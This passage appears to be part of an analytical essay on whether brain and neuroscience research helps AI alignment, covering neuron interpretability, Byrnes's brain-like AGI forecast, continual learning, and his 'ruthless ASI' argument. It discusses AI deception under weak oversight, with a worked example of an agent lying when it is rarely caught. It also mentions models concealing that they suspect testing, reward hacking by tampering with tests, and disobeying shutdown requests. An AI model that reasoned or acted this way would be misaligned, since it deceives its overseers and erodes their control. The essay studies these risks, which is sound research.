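Lesion studies are also more informative in a network. Jonas and Kording wrote that their lesions would have meant far more if they could have controlled exactly what the chip was computing. Researchers can give a language model two prompts that differ by one word and switch off the same neuron during both. They can also make changes that have no counterpart in surgery. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, moved neurons' outputs to other layers of the same model and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

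Interpretability researchers who borrow neuroscience's methods can also repeat its mistakes. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had run so many tests that some passed by chance. If a scan has 100,000 voxels and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a test by chance, about 100 will pass. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Researchers can check for this by running the same analysis on a trained network and a random one, and distrusting any pattern that appears in both. Neuroscientists lack this control because they have no untrained human brain to scan.

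### Can researchers read single neurons?

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains units that researchers call neurons. Neuron i calculates an activation aᵢ from the vector at one position, multiplies it by a fixed list of numbers wᵢ, and adds the result to the vector:

x ← x + Σ aᵢwᵢ

This lets researchers describe a neuron either by what activates it or by what it adds. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel author John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron appears to mix hacking with scripture, but in both cases it adds "John".

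For years, most interpretability researchers thought single neurons were hopeless to interpret. The best-known evidence was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that networks have fewer neurons than concepts to represent, so they pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained separate models, such as sparse autoencoders, to split a network's activity into cleaner features before studying it.

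Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped establish that view but rejected it in October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the famous neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata argues that neurons mostly come to detect related things as they learn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

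In a preliminary audit of one Qwen model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He calls the new view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

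Other studies have found similar results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellows programme, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, but the agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

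A model can be hard to read even when its individual neurons are readable, because it uses so many of them. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, and prediction error rose by only 2.9%. That left 320 of the 4,096 neurons that each layer had selected for a token. A model with 40 such layers would still use 12,800 neurons for every token, or 12.8 million activations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Across the 23 open models measured in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons overall, which makes them harder to read in one respect. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest.

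Critics quoted in *Media Monitor* are harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work inside. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because someone can understand nearly every part of a network without understanding what the parts do together.

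Patterns across many neurons may also explain more than individual neurons do. Neuroscientists call the study of such patterns population geometry, because it treats the activity of a group of cells as a point in a space with one dimension for each cell. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image model, the main directions of variation in this space gave more complete and easier-to-understand explanations than individual neurons did. Cammarata attributes the messiness of another early image model to its design, so this result may not hold for newer networks. Groups of neurons are still worth studying, because a motive such as a tendency to look after users could depend on thousands of neurons that each do something simple.

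Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks part by part. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on research that could help safety work within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. The work is urgent partly because models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what they compute.

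Partial understanding of a network is already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and that they helped an auditor find behaviours researchers had hidden in models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues translate whole activation vectors into words. One copy of a model describes a vector, another tries to rebuild the vector from the description, and reinforcement learning rewards accurate rebuilding. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the team checked these cases with other methods.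 Psychologists also worry about participants who guess the purpose of an experiment, but they usually have to rely on what the participants tell them.

### Knowing what to look for

Jonas and Kording suggested that a better theory would have helped them most. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. Findings about people can similarly help researchers search for motives in models. If Byrnes is right about Sympathy Reward, researchers could look for something in a model that becomes active when it represents a friend or user as happy. They could then suppress it and see whether the model still chose to help. Studying brains for this purpose is worthwhile if the resulting theory narrows the search enough to justify the effort.

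A theory based on humans can also narrow the search too much. Researchers who looked only for signs of human lying would miss a model that answers as Bob, the character who honestly knows nothing about the 2024 Olympics. A developer who wants to prevent false answers could instead look for whatever causes them, whether or not it resembles anything in a person.

This works less well when the aim is to give an AI good values, not just to remove a known fault. Humans are still the only example we have of agents with human values. A researcher who finds the neurons that make an assistant help its users still has to judge whether this amounts to caring about them, and what else a caring agent would do. People's lives contain far more evidence about that than any model's weights do. But this evidence does not prove that an agent with human values would be safe, since people with a lot of power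 have often misused it.

Most of this evidence comes from what people do and say, so researchers can collect it without examining brains. The case for studying human values is therefore stronger than the case for studying brains. Brain research adds most where behaviour leaves the cause uncertain. But researchers study the hypothalamic circuits that Byrnes considers decisive mainly in animals, so they have to show that these circuits work the same way in people before drawing conclusions about AI.

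Full access to networks therefore most weakens the case for using studies of people to predict how models will behave. If developers can put the assistant itself in a situation and inspect its internals, studies of people are mainly useful for suggesting what to test. The same access strengthens the case for borrowing methods from neuroscience, because recordings, lesions and stimulation all work better when researchers can reach every part of a system and repeat experiments exactly.

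Being able to inspect a network fully helps engineers copy a brain mechanism only after the hardest part, which is finding the mechanism. A language model's weights can't show them how the hypothalamus makes someone care about a friend, so they still need brain research, with all its limits. But once they have a candidate mechanism, they could build it into some of a thousand otherwise identical agents and compare how the agents develop, an experiment nobody could run on children.

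## Will future AI be more like a brain, and would that answer the objection?

Even if engineers worked out how the hypothalamus makes someone care about a friend, there would be no obvious place to put that circuit in today's language models, which normally receive no reward while people use them. Byrnes expects later AI to have a place for it. He accepts much of the disanalogy objection for language models but thinks it will fail for brain-like AGI, a possible future AI that learns and plans by the same main algorithms as the human brain, with or without human drives. The value of his research depends on that forecast. The Asterisk essay on his theory notes that many AI researchers think large enough language models can manage without continual learning or an explicit world model. If they are right, the essay says, his picture of the brain would be of little use for AI safety.

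### One working example

Byrnes sets out the forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He sets a high bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which should, for example, be able to write a business plan, found a company and raise its revenue to $1 billion a year without human help. He thinks language models will never do this, however much developers improve them, and that a simpler, more powerful learning algorithm is yet to be discovered.

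His main evidence is the human cortex. He describes it as 100 million copies of much the same small circuit, which start with random connections and learn everything from vision to science. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and evolution changed it little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that brain invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection with life on the savannah.

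Byrnes guesses that AI of this kind will arrive in 5 to 25 years. He thinks developers could train it from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that language models needed in 2022. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, that step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models.

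The cortex shows that such an algorithm can exist, but it is much weaker evidence about how soon anyone will find it. Byrnes himself points out that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another and that none has produced a practically useful simulation. To explain how so many well-funded researchers could miss a simple idea, he notes that mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize. That comparison shows that a discovery can take a long time, but it doesn't help estimate how long this one will take.

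### Five ways of coming closer

A brain changes its connections while it works. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI lacks it. To teach a finished model something permanently, developers have to retrain it on both old and new material. The news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to a driver who can't learn parallel parking without relearning to drive from scratch.

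Cheaper updates are becoming possible. A common method called LoRA leaves a large matrix of weights W alone and adds a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold only 65,536. Developers usually find B and A by further training. A commenter on Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) describes a shortcut that the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network produces the correction directly from new material. This can add a document's content to a model's weights almost at once.

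Many agents already have lasting memory, but it is less clear whether it helps them get better at their work. Asawa, a PhD student at UC Berkeley who designs tests for this, argues that the usual benchmarks measure how capable an agent is but not how much it learns.

A learned world model predicts what will happen next, including the results of the system's own actions. LeCun has built a research programme around this idea. According to Turing Post, his 2022 paper described agents that plan with a world model, and Meta later presented its video model V-JEPA 2 as a step towards such agents. He has since founded a company, AMI Labs. According to Smol AI (2026), a newsletter, he argues that predicting text is not enough for a grounded understanding of the world, and that an agent should plan using abstract summaries because the world is only partly predictable. Such a system might predict that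 a leaf will reach the ground without predicting each turn on the way down. However, V-JEPA 2 did poorly on Höfling and colleagues' stricter test, which suggests that world models don't necessarily resemble brains in detail.

Learning from action has advanced further. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes "Welcome to the Era of Experience", an essay in which the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton call for AI that learns from the results of its own actions and relies less on human data. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that Silver and Sutton date this era from 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after learning by trial and error with a proof checker. Sutton expects people to look back on language models as a "momentary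 fixation", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*.

So far, though, developers have mostly added reinforcement learning to language models instead of replacing them. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning still contributes little to the models' abilities. A 10,000-token attempt may end in a pass or fail, which carries at most 1 bit of information. If each token of ordinary text gives the model 2 bits it failed to predict, pretraining on the same length of text supplies 20,000 bits. In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes cited a study in which pretrained models given a thousand attempts usually found the answers that their reinforcement-trained versions found on the first try. Selecting one attempt from a thousand takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, though even that could be enough to change which character a model plays. Byrnes acknowledged that researchers outside AI companies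 may not know the best current methods.

Built-in rewards have changed least. According to Turing Post, Silver and Sutton want "grounded rewards", along with lifelong experience, physical action and non-human ways of reasoning. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes warns that programmers would have to write the reward function in code. A function that gives a robot a point for every square metre of bare floor would also reward it for removing the furniture, whereas someone who asks a chatbot in English how to tidy a room can expect it to know that the furniture should stay.

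### Can a language model build a new field?

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes gives two examples of continual learning: AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games by playing millions of them, and a person who spends 20 years becoming an expert. Both acquire new ways of thinking that build on one another, and can surpass any expert they could have copied. Byrnes wouldn't count learning facts faster or keeping better notes as continual learning.

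Byrnes proposes a thought experiment to show the difference. Developers would train a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then put a linear algebra textbook in its context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the book. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and how to multiply them. A transformer has to work out each of these ideas in earlier layers than the ideas that depend on it. If each unfamiliar idea took 10 layers, a model with 100 layers could work through a chain of only ten before producing its next token. It would then start again from the first layer, with the new token added to the text but its weights unchanged. A student, by contrast, would study for weeks, and the connections in her brain would change until the earlier ideas became easy.

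One commenter replied that written reasoning could remove this limit. A model could write an explanation of matrices that its early layers could process quickly, leaving later layers free for eigenvectors. Byrnes answered that such an explanation would be just another textbook. But a good explanation can shorten the chain of steps, so he needs to show that no explanation could shorten it enough. The commenter also argued that automating AI research might require much less new understanding than inventing linear algebra, because models already have knowledge of statistics, computer science and machine learning.

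Descendants of the transformer have meanwhile kept advancing. In September 2026, Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, a Quanta Magazine newsletter, that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Another language model found a long-sought mathematical structure on the six-dimensional sphere.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expected language models to help researchers find the next paradigm only as much as ordinary tools like Google or the programming library PyTorch do. The recent results suggest that they can already contribute more than that, at least in mathematics. This need not rule out a shift to brain-like AI, and could even make it happen sooner, because people who want to replace language models can use them too.

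Byrnes responded to earlier progress in the February interview, before these results. He said that if he had been forced to guess beforehand, he would probably have been surprised by what language models could do. He had also stopped predicting a "plateau", because a system can keep improving at some things while still lacking other abilities, as chess engines do. But he still thought that models worked best close to their training data, and that companies had spent billions on such data, especially for coding. He gave the example of Olympiad problems, which are new but can be solved with techniques found in tens of thousands of published solutions. In his view, a model has often already learned how to do something that a person would have to figure out.

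The Navier–Stokes result is harder to explain this way because there was no published solution to adapt. Byrnes could reply that the agents drew on a long human research programme, and that their result is still far from founding a new science. He imagines sealing a large population of AI systems in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years, then checking whether they have invented entire fields without new data from people. Nobody can run that test soon, and if Byrnes counted every smaller achievement as recombining what models already knew, his forecast would be almost impossible to refute in the meantime. The linear algebra test is more useful because a company could run it now, although it would be difficult to remove every trace of the subject from the training data.

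### A brain's learning without its kindness

Suppose Byrnes is right about the next paradigm. A system could still share the brain's learning algorithm and lack its social drives, just as two learners with the same rule came to prefer different corridors when their rewards differed. A world model doesn't supply the missing drives either. A planner of the kind Byrnes and LeCun describe would choose the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise a cost C:

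minimise C(s₁, …, s_T), where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here s is the state of the world, and the world model f predicts how each action will change it. Suppose a robot can deliver coffee in 40 seconds by treading on a cat, or in 60 seconds by walking round it. If C counts only seconds, the robot treads on the cat, even though f correctly predicts that this will hurt it. Adding a penalty of 30 to C for hurting the cat raises the first plan's total to 70, so the robot walks round. Improving f would make its predictions more accurate but would not add the penalty to C.

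Brain-like learning would therefore answer the objection for some motives but not others. Findings about how people come to want the signs of a reward, or lose interest when the reward stops, should apply better to a system that learns in the same way. Findings about childhood might also apply better, since the system would form its concepts while acting on the world.

The objection would become stronger in the case of kindness. A language model lacks Sympathy Reward, but it may have a substitute in what it learned from human text. A brain-like system trained mainly by its own experience would lack that substitute too. Unless its programmers gave it social drives, premise 3 would be much more plausible for this system than for today's chatbots, and findings about human friendship would be of little help in predicting how it would treat us.

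Byrnes goes further and predicts that such a system would be ruthless. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that AI has only two known ways to do impressive things. It can imitate people who do them, or search for actions that bring about a chosen result, which he calls consequentialism. He thinks the second method turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

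For example, suppose an agent gains 5 points by lying and loses 20 if it is caught. If its overseers catch half of all lies, lying has an expected value of 5 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the agent tells the truth. If it becomes clever enough that they catch only 10%, the expected value rises to 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3, so it lies. An agent that minded lying for its own sake would have a reason to stay honest in both cases.

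Byrnes expects the same problem if developers turn language models into open-ended learners. A model that keeps changing its weights needs some way to decide which of its new ideas to learn from, and its own output is not enough. If it answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, training it on a large sample of its own answers leaves those figures unchanged under ideal conditions. Sampling that favours likelier answers, for example by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, raises A's share to 69%, then 84%, then 96% over three rounds, whether or not A is correct. Byrnes concludes that the model must select ideas by their results, and that the kindness it got from human text will be diluted as it learns more this way.

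He thinks people escape this because of their social instincts, so he wants programmers to copy those instincts as well as the learning algorithm. Geoffrey Hinton has suggested a related idea, pointing to the maternal instinct that gives a baby so much influence over its more intelligent and powerful mother. Asterisk suggests researchers could investigate such instincts, perhaps by comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. But it warns that even a complete understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not show how to steer a superintelligence.

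Silver and Sutton also expect powerful agents to learn from experience, but they are much less worried about controlling them. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees with their forecast but strongly rejects their view that they know, at least in outline, how to make such agents obey people or care about human welfare.

### Does learning from results make an agent ruthless?

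Several commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* think Byrnes has left out some possibilities. One points out that people constantly learn from surprises, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a result. World models do learn this way, but that doesn't fully answer Byrnes, because an agent with an accurate world model still needs some basis for choosing what to do.

The same commenter makes a better point about dilution. Suppose a model is pretrained on 10 trillion tokens and then learns from 90 trillion tokens of its own experience. Pretraining is now a tenth of what it has learned from, and that share keeps falling. But if developers devote a tenth of the continuing training to the model's character, that share stays the same however long the model learns. The model might also reinforce its existing values by using them to judge new experiences, as people do. The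 commenter thinks this would probably keep models nice, but is less confident about superintelligence.

Whether character training works depends on what it rewards. If it rewards only behaviour that looks kind to the developers, a capable agent could learn to look kind when they are watching, and would again be calculating whether to lie. If researchers can also check the agent's internals, or test it in situations it doesn't recognise as tests, they are more likely to reward kind motives.

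Another commenter asks whether a model could imitate the whole process by which people invent things, including the social instincts that restrain them. Byrnes doubts it. He thinks a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but can't learn from such examples how the person changed well enough to learn a subject nobody has studied. This is the same disagreement as the one over linear algebra, so evidence from that test would bear on both.

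Commercial pressure might help too. A commenter on *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* suggests that developers may have to solve reward hacking, in which an AI earns its score without doing what they wanted, before they can reach extreme capabilities. An agent that tampers with its tests is of little use to a company that needs working software. But customers can complain only about the cheating they discover, so this pressure might remove only the obvious kinds.

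Recent evidence suggests that ability and danger are less tightly linked than an older argument claimed. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a 2023 post, held that language models were safe for the same reason they were limited. They could not plot towards distant goals, so they would never do anything "really interesting". The Navier–Stokes result contradicts that prediction, yet recent models in Biyani and colleagues' tests disobeyed only a few percent of verified shutdown requests. Ability seems to have grown faster than open resistance, though obeying a shutdown request doesn't prove that a model has no hidden aims.

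In a reply to the post, one critic gave about a 15% chance that AI could automate research and development without being able to plan much inside a single pass through the network. People could then hope to read its plans in its written reasoning, though that hope has weakened as models' written reasoning has become less complete.

In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Byrnes lists three arguments for expecting ruthless AI: competition between AIs, competition among the motives inside one AI, and the effects of training. He says none is airtight, though he considers the argument from training very strong. That argument is strongest for an agent whose values all come from a score it can obtain dishonestly. He has not yet shown that learning from results would eventually overwhelm every other influence on an agent's character.

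### What would change the forecast

The forecast about paradigms and the warning about ruthlessness could turn out differently. If a language model learned whole new fields but grew less kind as it did so, Byrnes would be wrong about the first and right about the second. Over the next few years, researchers could look for the following:

| Where to look | Evidence for Byrnes | Evidence for his critics |
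|---|---|---|
| A language model trained without linear algebra, then given a textbook | It cannot go beyond the book, even with plenty of time to write notes | It develops ideas that the book does not contain |
| Learning algorithms unrelated to language models | One learns many unrelated skills quickly, using little computing power and no human examples | They remain confined to narrow tasks while language models keep advancing |
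| A model that updates its weights for months, with continuing character training | It becomes less considerate where kindness earns no reward | Its behaviour there stays steady as its abilities grow |
| Capable reinforcement learning agents that never learned from human text | They deceive or harm others whenever it pays, unless programmers add social drives | They stay considerate without such drives, even when nobody can catch them |

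The last two tests would need agents that believed nobody was watching, since both sides expect agents to behave well under supervision. Small agents in simple games would provide only weak evidence, because they may not understand deception.

Evidence from a new learning algorithm could also come late. Byrnes guesses that if LeCun's approach or something like it succeeds, superintelligence will follow within two years of the first obvious signs, such as solving problems that language models can't. Dulac's group and others have spent years tracing social circuits in mice, and according to Asterisk, testing Byrnes's theory would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. Engineers who waited for those first signs before looking for a social drive to copy would probably not find one in time.
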